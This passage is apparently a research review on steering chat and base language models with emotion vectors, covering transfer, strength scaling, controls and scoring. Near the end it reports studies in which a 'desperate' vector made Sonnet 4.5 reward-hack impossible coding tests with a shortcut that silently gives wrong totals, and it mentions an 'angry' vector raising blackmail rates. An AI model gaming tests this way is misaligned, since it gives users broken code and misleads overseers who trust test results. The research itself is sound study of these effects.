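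In Llama 3.1 8B, how well a vector transfers from the base model to the chat model depends heavily on the concept. The base model's truthfulness vectors worked almost as well as the chat model's own, and its reasoning vectors kept about three-quarters of their benefit, but its refusal vector had very little effect. The two models' analogy vectors pointed in largely different directions, though Xu did not test whether the base model's vector could still steer the chat model. The arrangement of emotions was very similar in the two models (0.950). None of these results allows a confident prediction of how well a sadness vector would transfer.

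Post-training can also change how strongly a direction affects the output. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* and the other emotion studies do not test this by comparing a base model with its chat version, but *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies directions for choosing a tool, such as a calculator or a search function, in both kinds of model. At the last layer used for steering, the directions from chat models lined up 1.5 to 1.9 times more strongly with the token for the intended tool than those from base models did. In a 270-million-parameter model, the base version had more internal features specific to tools than the chat version, but steering the base version did not work.

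Xu found a similar pattern with analogies, steering each model with its own vector. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance to the question and the quality of the analogy, and Xu combined the three grades. The best combined score for Gemma 2 27B was 1.88 in the base version and 3.87 in the chat version. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the scores were 3.05 and 3.14.

Part of the gap in Gemma comes from the grading, because a base model that continues a question instead of answering it gets a low grade for relevance whatever the vector does. But steering also changed the next-token probabilities of Gemma 2 9B much less in the base version than in the chat version. An emotion vector could likewise have little effect in the base model it came from and more in the chat model. The researcher would then have to find out why before using the base model as a baseline for judging suppression.

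Gemma 2 gives a cleaner comparison than Qwen for an experiment on what post-training changed. Qwen's developers included instruction data in the base model's training, and Xu thinks this is why steering already works in that model. A Qwen base model may therefore have learned some of an assistant's habits before post-training. According to Xu, Gemma 2's base model was trained without such data.

The size of the change in behaviour may affect how well a vector transfers. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested vectors for 40 sets of questions in two chat models. They computed each vector under one set of instructions and used it under another, such as instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors worked less well where the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two settings, but the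 correlations were weak (−0.26 and −0.46), and both settings always used the same model.

If the relation also holds between base and chat models, vectors would transfer worst for the emotions whose expression post-training changed most. Poor transfer would then exaggerate the apparent suppression of the most suppressed emotions, which makes it even more important to test the chat-derived vector on the same prompts.

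No one has yet published a measurement of how emotion vectors from a base model affect a chat model. The closest result is for transfer from chat to base. Hollowell notes that Sofroniew and colleagues shifted their base model's preferences by steering it along emotion vectors. This is mildly encouraging because reasoning vectors transferred less well from chat to base than from base to chat, but a shift in preferences doesn't show that a vector can make a chat model write sadly.

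### Comparing the vectors before injection

The researcher can check the direction without steering. Both models read the same emotional stories as plain text, and the researcher computes a vector for each emotion at each layer, using the same tokens, subtraction and cleaning for both models. The researcher then compares the base-derived and chat-derived vectors at matching layers.

The procedure has to be identical for both models, because small differences in procedure can affect the result more than post-training does. Jeong had Mistral 7B's chat model write its own stories and changed only the numerical precision, from 8 bits to 16. The two resulting arrangements of emotions correlated at only 0.215, whereas those of the base and chat versions correlated at 0.985 under a uniform procedure. Some of that drop may have come from changes in the stories, which is another reason to give both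 models the same fixed text.

Even with identical procedures, noise in the vectors lowers their cosine. To correct for this, the researcher can divide the story topics into halves, A and B, and compute each vector twice. With $b_A$ and $b_B$ for the base model and $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the chat model, the corrected cosine is

$$k = \frac{\cos(b_A, c_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(b_A, b_B)\,\cos(c_A, c_B)}}$$

If the similarity between vectors from the two halves is 0.9 within each model and 0.72 between the models, the corrected similarity is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8. The correction assumes that the noise in the two halves is independent. It becomes unstable if the similarity within either model is very low, in which case the extraction needs more work before the models are compared.

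The cosine for sadness is also hard to interpret on its own, so the researcher can compare the base model's sad vector with the chat model's vectors for all 171 emotions and see which it resembles most. In the rotated example, the closest match would be "angry". A match with "gloomy" would be less worrying, because near-synonyms have almost the same vector even within one model.

A high cosine could still come from vocabulary, since both models read the same stories. The second part of the test therefore uses new text and asks whether the base-derived vector can pick out sadness as the chat model reads. Keeman's scenes are suitable because they are publicly available, contain no emotion words and did not come from Claude. For each scene *x*, the researcher averages the chat model's residual stream over the tokens to get $\bar h_x$, and computes

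$$r(x) = (\bar h_x - m)\cdot\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}$$

where *m* is the average of $\bar h_x$ over all the scenes. Subtracting *m* removes the baseline level that made Hollowell's first test on implied emotion fail, and here the researcher decides on the correction in advance. The vector passes if scenes of grief generally score higher on "sad" than the other scenes do.

Researchers should also run the same scenes through the base model, and test the chat-derived vector on them in the chat model. Suppose the base-derived vector ranks a sad scene above another scene 95 percent of the time in the base model but only 60 percent of the time in the chat model. If the chat-derived vector reaches 95 percent in the chat model, that model still represents sadness, but along a different direction. If the chat-derived vector also reaches only 60 percent, the representation may have weakened. If the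 base-derived vector does badly even in the base model, its score in the chat model is not evidence about the effects of post-training.

The reading test is also worth repeating with the scenes inside a conversation, once as the user's message and once as the assistant's reply. Post-training concentrates on conversations, so the chat model may process a plain story much as the base model does but represent sadness differently when it writes as the assistant. The steering will take place in the assistant's reply, so showing that the vector works on plain stories is not enough.

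If the direction has moved, the researcher may still be able to use the base-derived vector by translating it. The researcher runs both models on a large amount of neutral text and fits a matrix that converts the base model's activations into the chat model's. Multiplying the sad vector by this matrix gives its counterpart in the chat model, without using any of the chat model's responses to emotional text. In the two-number example, the matrix would be the quarter-turn, converting (1, 0) into (0, 1), the correct vector for sad.

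*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) shows that a similar translation can work between models that process images and text. The researchers fitted the translation on material such as neutral faces, then used it to move emotion vectors from other models into Gemma 3. Adding the translated vectors made Gemma more likely to name the matching emotion, while random vectors had no such selective effect.

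The same experiment shows the risk of choosing vectors by cosine alone. Vectors from individual models had cosines of 0.70 to 0.75 with Gemma's own. A consensus vector, which combined several models, had a cosine of only 0.63 but a larger effect. The cosine can identify a vector that points in a very different direction from Gemma's, but it can't rank good candidates by how well they will steer.

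Reading emotions with the vector tests a different part of the model from steering with it. In Gemma 2 27B, the activations at layer 31 depend on the layers up to that point, while the effect of adding a vector there depends on the 15 layers that follow. A base-derived vector can therefore detect sadness reliably in the chat model and still fail to make it write sadly. If that happens and the chat-derived vector also fails, it makes sense to check whether the later layers are blocking the effect.

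## Adding the vector and setting its strength

Adding the vector takes one line of arithmetic, but the result depends on where the researcher adds it and on the vector's length. Published studies differ on both, so a strength of 0.05 in one can change the model's activations more than a strength of 0.5 in another.

### The formula

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* scales the added vector to the length of the residual stream at each token. If the researcher uses the layer's average length instead, every token gets the same push, and it is easier to state how large the push was. The operation is then

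$$h'_{\ell,t}=h_{\ell,t}+s\,n_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

where ℓ is the layer, *t* is the token, $n_\ell$ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and *s* is the steering strength.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes emotion directions from the chat version of Llama 3 70B, also divides each vector by its length, so that a single number controls the strength. *Steering Awareness* (2025) does not rescale its vectors after averaging. A base-derived and a chat-derived vector may differ in length, and without rescaling, the longer one would seem to work better.

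The vector's original length is still worth recording because it allows steering to be compared with the effect of reading a story. Suppose that sad stories move the residual stream by 6 along the vector on average, and that the stream has a length of 200. Reading a sad story is then equivalent to steering at a strength of 0.03, so steering at 0.3 pushes the model ten times as far as the stories do.

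### Layers and tokens

Steering at one layer is the easiest to interpret, because the vector can affect only the layers after it. Two studies of chat models do this. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a direction for pain and asked the models whether anything had changed. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether models later avoid something they processed while steered towards an unpleasant state. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) instead added the vector at layers 11 to 20, and Jeong added it at every layer.

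A vector added at too late a layer may do little even if nothing is blocking it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat with vectors taken from the chat model for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. The effect was strongest around layer 13, and a vector from layer 13 lost much of its effect when they added it at about layer 17 or later. They suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then.

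That comparison used the same multiplier at every layer, although the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this could have skewed the choice of layer. Setting the strength as a fraction of $n_\ell$ avoids the problem. The researcher can choose the layer by steering the base model, use the same layer in the chat model, and then try a few neighbouring layers in case post-training changed which one works best.

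Where the vector is added affects how to interpret an emotional reply. Emotion vectors are not specific to the assistant, so adding "sad" to the user's message could make the chat model treat the user as sad and reply with sympathy. That reply would be weak evidence about the assistant's own voice. Adding the vector from the tokens that open the assistant's turn onward is safer. Including those opening tokens matters because Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion activations on the last token before the reply predict those in the reply.

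Text that a model writes while steered also stays in the conversation and influences what comes next. To control for this, Ferrara turned the vector off, showed each model its own altered answer again, and asked the same question. Any emotion the model could name then might have come from the text alone. For the base-to-chat experiment, it is simpler to start a new conversation for every prompt.

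### Converting between units

Some studies give the length of the added vector instead of a fraction. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) steered reasoning models towards emotions such as fear and anger to see how their decisions changed. It found that lengths of 20 to 40 worked best in Qwen-3-4B. The published ranges look very far apart.

| Study | Where the vector goes | Strength |
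|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues, choosing between activities | Middle layers, only the words describing an activity | 0.5 of average length |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, blackmail and coding tests | Throughout the blackmail test; similar steering in coding | −0.1 to 0.1, with examples at 0.05 |
| Jeong | Every layer | 0.005 to 0.05 of length |
| Ferrara | One layer, task and answer | 0.3 to 1.5 of average length |
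| Berg and Kaiser | Middle layer, prompt and reply | At most 0.15 to 0.70, depending on the model |
| Tak and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B | Two layers, all tokens | Length 20 to 40 |
| Tak and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B | Two layers, all tokens | Length 80 to 100 |
| Tak and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B-Thinking | Two layers, all tokens | Length 8 to 10 |

All the vectors that these studies added to chat models came from chat models. Jeong also steered base models with their own vectors, as did Berg and Kaiser in one test. None of the strength ranges comes from adding a base model's vector to a chat model.

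Dividing a length by $n_\ell$ converts it into a fraction. If $n_\ell$ were 200, lengths of 20 to 40 would be strengths of 0.1 to 0.2. Without each model's value of $n_\ell$, the figures from Tak and colleagues don't show that Qwen-3-8B is harder to steer than Olmo, because Qwen's residual stream may be longer. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by choosing a fraction first and multiplying it by the average length.

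The number of layers can make an even bigger difference. If the stream has length 200, a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 10 at one layer. Adding that vector at each of 28 layers contributes up to 280 in total if nothing cancels it, which is 1.4 times the stream's length. On the same assumption, Jeong's strengths of 0.005 to 0.05 contribute a total of about 0.14 to 1.4 times the stream's length in a 28-layer model. This range overlaps heavily with the strengths that Ferrara and Berg and Kaiser used at one layer.

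These totals are only a rough guide, because later layers may amplify or counteract vectors added at earlier ones. Berg and Kaiser also found that the same summed strength generally had a larger effect on the model's later choices when they applied it in one exposure instead of six.

Sofroniew and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 when steering a few words and at most 0.1 when steering through a whole test. The number of tokens steered may explain part of this difference. Panickssery and colleagues likewise suggest that steering fewer tokens might allow stronger steering before the text deteriorates.

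Even the average length depends on how the researcher computes it. Ferrara averaged over the final tokens of eight prompts, while Berg and Kaiser took the root mean square over every token in a set of neutral passages. For two tokens of length 100 and 300, the ordinary mean is 200 and the root mean square is 224. The researcher should therefore measure $n_\ell$ the same way and on the same text in both the base and chat models, and report it with the strengths.

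### Controls

The base model's response shows the vector's normal effect, but comparing it with the chat model's response requires giving both models prompts in the same format. Prompts for chat models normally use a chat template, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes as extra tokens that mark where the user's text begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. A base model may respond less to a vector in this unfamiliar format than in plain text, so the researcher should steer it in both. If the base model writes sadly in plain text but not in the template, a flat reply from the chat model could be due to the format.

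Comparing the base model's vector with one computed from the chat model for the same emotion shows whether post-training changed the direction. Such a change may be a smaller problem than the results for analogies and refusal suggest. Berg and Kaiser computed a valence vector separately from the base and chat versions of OLMo 2 32B by subtracting the average for unpleasant passages from the average for pleasant ones. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.995, so the component of one perpendicular to the other is only about a tenth of its length.

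The valence vector from OLMo's base model should therefore steer the chat model almost exactly as the chat model's own vector does, although Berg and Kaiser added only the chat-derived vector to the chat model. Vectors for single emotions may be less stable than the valence vector, which pools several emotions. OLMo would still be a good first model for the experiment, because a failure there would be hard to attribute to a change in the vector's direction between the base and chat models.

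Random vectors show what any push of the same size would do. If a random vector also makes the chat model drop its disclaimers, the sadness vector cannot take the credit. But Ferrara points out that two vectors of equal length may disrupt the output to different degrees. Ferrara therefore rescaled three random vectors until each changed the model's next-token probabilities about as much as the pain vector did. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

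$$D=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token *i* without and with steering. It is 0 if steering changes nothing and at most 0.69. If steering moves the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.10. Ferrara fed the model its own unsteered answers while measuring this, so that differences in earlier words could not affect the result, and matched the average divergence to within 3 percent.

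The experiment needs random vectors of the same length as the emotion vector, as well as rescaled ones. With equal lengths, the divergence can reveal an effect that doesn't show in the text. At a strength of 0.05, the "desperate" vector raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating on one coding task from 30 to 100 percent, yet Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear sign of emotion in the example they printed. If a sadness vector changes the probabilities much more than random vectors of the same length do, but the replies don't sound sad, the later layers are responding to the vector in some other way.

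Random directions carry little meaning, so the researcher also needs a base-derived vector for a concept other than emotion. Berg and Kaiser built chat-derived vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, using much the same procedure as for their valence vector. In their tests, these vectors usually moved the model's answers towards the intended word. Base-derived versions would test whether concepts in general transfer to the chat model. If "indoor" works at the same strength in both models and "sad" does not, the obstacle is more likely to be specific to emotion.

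The last control is a plain instruction to sound sad, with no vector. If the chat model follows it, the model can still write sad text for that prompt, so a flat reply under steering needs another explanation. However, an instruction can affect a model differently from a vector. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen models to act afraid, the models reasoned about what a frightened person would choose. Under a chat-derived fear vector, the reasoning sounded frightened, with phrases such as "I'm shaking". A base model may not follow instructions, so its control is a sad opening passage to continue.

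The researcher should also test the instruction and the vector separately before combining them, because their effects can add up. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to answers that accept being changed by developers. It was 0.57 by default, 0.79 with an instruction, 0.83 with a chat-derived vector and 0.93 with both.

### Prompts

The experiment needs at least four kinds of prompt. With only one kind, researchers cannot tell a general change of tone from a change in what the model says about itself.

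A neutral task, such as explaining how to descale a kettle, does not call for emotion, so any clear sadness in the answer probably comes from the vector. The test is also demanding, because a list of instructions may leave little room for sadness.

The second prompt comes from an emotional user, such as someone whose dog died that morning. A chat model is often warm to such a user without steering. In Sonnet 4.5, the "loving" vector was active in all twelve of the emotional scenarios that Sofroniew and colleagues tried. The effect of a vector that doesn't fit the situation, such as "angry" or "happy", is therefore easier to detect than the effect of "sad".

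The third is a direct question about the model's feelings. Ferrara used several wordings, including one that mentioned a possible intervention and one that just asked how the model felt right now. The simpler question is better for the main test, because mentioning an intervention gives the model a reason to guess that something is wrong.

The fourth is a request for a story about someone else, which lets the model express emotion without claiming to feel it. Its wording should be as close as possible to that of the question about the model. Berg and Kaiser, for example, changed "You are now in" a place to "Maya is now in" it. If a sadness vector makes Maya sad but doesn't change how the assistant describes itself, the vector has transferred to the chat model, and whatever limits its effect concerns the assistant's self-description.

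### The scoring sheet

One reply can sound sad, claim a feeling and disclaim it, so the sheet needs a separate column for each. These invented replies show how to fill in the columns.

| Reply | Emotional tone | First-person claim | Disclaimer | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her coat still hung by the door. She couldn't bear to move it." | Sad, −2 | No | No | 5 |
| "I feel so alone today, though I can't know whether an AI feels anything." | Sad, −2 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
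| "As an AI, I don't have feelings. What would you like to work on?" | Neutral, 0 | No | Yes | 5 |
| "tears grief lonely lonely tears the the" | Sad, −2 | No | No | 1 |

The rating scales follow Berg and Kaiser, who had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate each passage for valence from −3 to 3 and for coherence from 1 to 5. Valence alone cannot distinguish sadness from anger, so the judge should also name the emotion. The judge should see only the reply, not the vector or its strength, and people should check a sample of the ratings. Ferrara used a judge from a different model family for the free-text answers, which reduces the risk that the judge will overlook habits it shares with the model it is rating.

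The sheet also needs a rule for polite phrases such as "I'm happy to help" and "I'm sorry to hear that." These are literally first-person claims of feeling, but chat models write them all the time, so counting them would make an ordinary assistant look emotional and could hide a real change under steering. It is simplest to leave them out of the first-person column and count them separately.

### Sweeping the strength

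The researcher starts with the base model and doubles the strength until the text breaks down, for example using seven settings from 0.02 to 1.28 at one layer. The researcher then tests the chat model with the same prompts and strengths. The range has to be wide because the highest usable strength varies between models. With chat-derived vectors, the strongest setting that passed Berg and Kaiser's checks was 0.15 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.70 for Mistral Small 24B. For steering at every layer, Jeong recommends starting at 0.005.

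Two numbers summarise each sweep. The lowest effective strength is the smallest one at which the emotion appears clearly more often than with random vectors. The highest coherent strength is the largest one before too many replies become incoherent. These invented results show an example sweep:

| Strength | Sad tone, "sad" vector | Sad tone, random vectors | Coherent replies, "sad" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
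| 0.1 | 6% | 4% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 5% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 7% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 9% | 40% |

If the researcher requires a gap of 20 percentage points and at least 75 percent coherent replies, the lowest effective strength is 0.2 and the highest coherent strength is 0.4. Testing more strengths between 0.1 and 0.2, and between 0.4 and 0.8, would make both figures more precise. The tone columns should count only coherent replies, because an incoherent string of sad words could otherwise be scored as sad writing. The results at every strength are worth keeping because effects don't always grow with strength. In Sonnet 4.5, the "angry" vector raised the rate of blackmail most at about 0.025 and less at higher strengths.

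The 75 percent threshold comes from Berg and Kaiser, who used simple rules to reject broken text. A reply failed if it had fewer than four words, if more than half of its three-word sequences were repeats, or if it had too few distinct words. These rules take little compute, but the four-word minimum would reject a coherent answer like "I am sad", so replies to direct questions need the judge's coherence score instead.

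Berg and Kaiser also checked that the emotion had reached the text. They had the model reread its steered replies without the vector added, and tested whether its activations shifted along the valence direction. This is better than measuring activations during steering, which rise partly because the researcher has added the vector to them. But the test still uses the same vector to measure the shift, so it could respond to words typical of the emotion. It should supplement the tone scores rather than replace them.

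The prompts used to choose the strength should not also be used for the final results, because picking the best of several strengths favours those that scored well by chance. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses 200 instructions to choose among five strengths and 800 others to score the steering. A base-to-chat experiment can split its prompts the same way, with all four kinds in both parts.

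A chat model's text may become incoherent before it becomes sad. When the emotion did not appear, Berg and Kaiser kept the model in their study and used the strongest setting that still produced coherent text. The same rule is essential here because dropping these models would remove the cases where post-training might have had the largest effect. If the last coherent setting was 0.4, the researcher should record the lowest effective strength as "not reached by 0.4".

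## Whether emotional expression returns

No published experiment appears to have added emotion vectors from a base model to a chat model, so the evidence on whether emotional expression returns comes from vectors taken from chat models. These results suggest roughly the most that base-derived vectors could achieve. If a chat model still writes flatly when steered with its own sadness vector, a vector from the base model probably won't work either. If its own vector does work, the chat model can still express sadness when steered, but whether the base model's vector would have the same effect is unknown.

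### What readers notice

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested whether people perceive the emotion in steered text. They computed vectors from nearly 54,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels and added them at every layer of a Llama 3 8B chat model. The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, once for each combination of six emotions and eight strengths. Ten people read the texts for each prompt and rated how strongly every text conveyed each emotion, from 0 to 7. In total, 190 people gave more than 7,000 judgements.

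| Target emotion | Average rating, no steering | Average rating, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Steering made five of the six emotions clearly recognizable in the text, but steering toward surprise had no effect. The text was usually easy to follow at strengths up to about 0.15, well below the maximum of 0.35. These strengths are multiples of each vector's original length, so they cannot be compared with strengths expressed as fractions of the residual stream.

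Before steering, joy was rated much higher than the other emotions, so this model's ordinary tone is mildly cheerful. That fits the idea that post-training favours some emotions over others, but nobody rated texts from the base model, which may be just as cheerful.

Diallo and colleagues used an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 because it was easier to steer than the standard version, though they give no figures for the comparison. Ordinary safety training may make a chat model harder to steer toward emotional expression, but the variant's extra training may also have changed other things. Whatever the reason, the ratings may overstate how well steering works on an ordinary chat model.

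An automatic emotion classifier also scored the texts. For disgust, fear and sadness, its scores matched the rise and fall of the human ratings almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 or more across the eight strengths. For anger, its score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, and it labelled much of the change as disgust. Human raters also noticed more disgust and sadness in those texts, but they did notice the anger. The raters often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, one person's ratings of sadness scored 0.24 and the average of ten people's ratings scored 0.71. A single reader's ratings are therefore a weak check on a judge model's sadness scores.

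Jeong used the same classifier to check steering in nine small models, five base and four chat. In 37 of 40 pairs of steered and unsteered texts, the emotion shifted in the intended direction. Jeong doesn't report separate counts for base and chat models. But if the pairs were spread evenly across the models, most of the chat models' texts must have shifted, even if all three failures came from chat models.

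The classifier has only seven categories, and calm is not one of them. When Jeong steered GPT-2, an old base model, from aggressive to calm, increasing the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised the probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527. The text had evidently changed a lot, but "joy" was only the nearest available label. On the passages Jeong had prepared for extraction, the classifier's label matched the intended emotion in 14 of 15 cases for basic emotions and 13 of 45 for subtler ones. The classifier can therefore help assess steering toward "sad" or "angry", but a poor score for "guilty" or "brooding" would be very weak evidence that the steering had failed.

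### Vectors and instructions

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* reports the highest success rate, with the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B expressing the chosen emotion in 99.65 percent of its replies. The researchers gave the model short accounts of everyday events, such as a manager praising a report submitted to them. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the intended emotion, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand.

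The first test used ordinary steering at the last token of the user's message. The strength setting of 8 multiplies the root mean square of the residual stream's 3,072 numbers, so the vector added at each of ten layers is 8/√3072, or about 0.14, times the length of the residual stream vector. This steering succeeded in 91 percent of cases overall but in only 68 percent for surprise.

To improve on it, they looked for the parts of the model that produce each emotion. They ranked neurons by how strongly each one pushes the residual stream along the emotion vector. They ranked attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, by how far the emotion's activation fell when they switched the head off. They call the top-ranked parts, about 560 across the model, an emotion circuit. Adding activity typical of the emotion to these parts alone gave the 99.65 percent, and surprise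 rose to 100 percent.

But the same model reached 98.96 percent when given an instruction such as "Always reply in anger". It could already express all six emotions, so the circuit did not restore a missing ability but made the model express an emotion without being asked. The judge was also told which emotion to look for and could only answer yes or no, so a reply with a few theatrical exclamations could score as well as a subtle one.

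The chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B behaved quite differently. These are the percentages of replies that matched the target emotion:

| Emotion | Instruction | Ordinary steering | Circuit at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 91 | 93 | 87 |
| Surprise | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Anger | 96 | 1 | 18 |
| Sadness | 87 | 5 | 57 |
| Fear | 94 | 0 | 41 |
| Disgust | 88 | 4 | 100 |

The researchers suspect that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions. Qwen can write angrily on request, but steering its activations towards anger has almost no effect. If they are right, this would be an example of what the blocking account describes. But they did not steer the base version of Qwen, so they cannot say whether post-training created the resistance.

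Stronger steering can also produce emotional expression. In *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) steered the same Qwen chat model with vectors taken from that model itself, adding them at every layer. A classifier's average probability for anger rose from 14 percent without steering to 33 percent with the anger vector and 95 percent with the vector doubled. For sadness, it rose from 22 to 36 and then 67 percent. The two studies score emotion differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But 95 percent for anger is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model cannot express anger under steering. The first method may have been too weak for Qwen.

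The situation in the prompt also made a large difference. With the circuit at double strength, Qwen's replies sounded sad 32 percent of the time when the event was good news and 96 percent when it was bad. A researcher who tested sadness only on cheerful or neutral prompts could easily mistake a poor fit between the emotion and the prompt for suppression.

### A baseline that was not flat

Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, start from the view that alignment flattens chat models' emotional expression. They steered three chat models with a method called EmoVec, and GPT-4o rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers expressed the intended emotion. The scores are averages over eight emotions.

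| Chat model | Unsteered | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 50 | Gain at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.5 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 70B | 71.3 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 20% |

The gains are relative to the unsteered score and amount to 12 to 15 points. The unsteered answers were already expressive on the scale given to GPT-4o, which describes scores from 61 to 80 as strong and vivid expression. The prompts invited emotion, and the chat models responded accordingly. One prompt describes a partner who has spent much of the couple's emergency fund without asking, followed by the question "how do you feel inside?" Steering made the answers more intense, but without a base model for comparison, the results don't show whether alignment had reduced emotional expression.

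EmoVec also adds its vector after the last layer, so at each step the vector can only change the scores of the possible next tokens. It makes certain words more likely, much as the last-layer vector for mathematical reasoning did. This can produce convincing emotional prose, because each emotional word influences what the model writes next. But it does not test whether the chat model's layers still respond to a representation of sadness, which is the question in the base-to-chat experiment.

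The way Yong and colleagues compute the vector is also puzzling. For each scenario, they take the difference between the model's activations for a neutral answer and for an emotional one. Most methods average these differences to get the emotion vector, but their equations subtract that average from each difference. Suppose two sad scenarios give (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average, (3, 0), is what the two have in common, so it is the natural sadness vector. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which reflect only how the scenarios differ. The method then removes the main directions of variation and uses the largest one that remains. If the code follows the equations, it is unclear why the result should point towards sadness. Anyone building on EmoVec should compare its vectors with plain averages and with random vectors of the same length.

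The sadness scores need particular care because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.57 for sadness, compared with 0.75 on average. The study's largest gain was also for sadness, from 61 to 91 in the 70B model.

### Did alignment suppress an existing ability?

The most direct claim comes from Dong and colleagues, who hold that language models can inherently express emotion and that strong alignment with human values has suppressed this ability. Their examples seem to support this well. When asked how it felt on first tasting spoiled food at a party, the Llama 3.1 8B chat model replied that a language model has no taste buds. With the disgust vector added, it replied that its stomach had dropped.

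To get the vectors, the researchers had each model answer 500 questions twice, once neutrally and once with one of five emotions, and averaged the differences in activations. They then tested eleven models on 400 questions, 250 emotional and 150 neutral. For most of these tests they used the average of the five emotion vectors, which they call the "base" vector, though the name does not refer to a base model.

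Steering with this general vector raised the share of answers that a classifier labelled emotional from 33 to 85 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, and doubling the vector raised it to 100 percent. In Vicuna, another chat model, the share rose only from 56 to 62 percent. In the Qwen 2.5 model, it fell from 57 to 50 percent with the original vector but rose to 83 percent with the doubled one. The 250 emotional test questions came from the same set used to make the vectors, which may have improved the results slightly.

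These results show that chat models can write more emotionally than they usually do. The study never compares a base model with the chat model made from it, so it doesn't show that the models once wrote this way and then stopped. The ability was already apparent without steering, when the classifier labelled between 33 and 65 percent of the answers emotional.

One detail is weak evidence against the claim. The Gemma model is listed as "gemma-7b", which is Google's name for the base version. If that is the version tested, a base model was less emotional without steering than every chat model in the comparison except Llama 3.1, with 44 percent of its answers labelled emotional. The evidence is weak because base models often fail to answer the question, and only 61 percent of Gemma's answers were on topic. Testing the claim properly requires comparing the base and chat versions of the same model.

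Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion vector activations in the base and chat versions of Sonnet 4.5, without steering. They gave both versions the same prompts and measured the activations just before the reply. The pattern across emotions was similar in the two versions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. From base to chat, activations shifted towards gloomier and less exuberant emotions, with "sad" among those that increased. This shift was similar on both kinds of prompt (a correlation of 0.90).

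The replies changed accordingly. One user wrote that they had given up most of their friends to spend time with the model. The base model answered warmly about their "special connection", while the chat model's reply was blunter and expressed more worry. The second reply doesn't seem less emotional. For this model, at least, it is too simple to say that chat training suppresses emotional expression in general, and a researcher should expect a different answer for "exuberant" than for "sad".

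### Changed conduct without a changed tone

An emotion vector can also have a large effect that a reader would miss. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 for reward hacking (getting a task to count as done without doing it) on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. The model could either admit this or cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code.

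With the chat-derived "desperate" vector, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time at a strength of −0.1 and about 70 percent of the time at +0.1. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. The model cheated in about 65 percent of cases when steered strongly against calm and in about 10 percent when steered strongly towards it.

One task asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers. The hardest test allows a ten-thousandth of a second for 100,000 numbers, and Python's built-in function takes about five times that. But the numbers in the tests happen to be evenly spaced, like 0, 1, 2, 3, and for such a list there is a shortcut:

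$$\text{sum}=\frac{n}{2}\,(\text{first}+\text{last})$$

where *n* is how many numbers there are. In one unsteered run, Sonnet 4.5 tried several approaches, concluded that the time limit was probably too strict, and left the honest solution in place. Under "desperate" at 0.05, it wrote code that checks whether the first ten numbers are evenly spaced and, if so, applies the shortcut to the entire list. A list that breaks the pattern at the eleventh number would get a wrong total with no warning.

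The text of that steered run reads like ordinary debugging, and nothing in it sounds desperate. The model remarked that one test was taking too long and proposed to look at it "more carefully".

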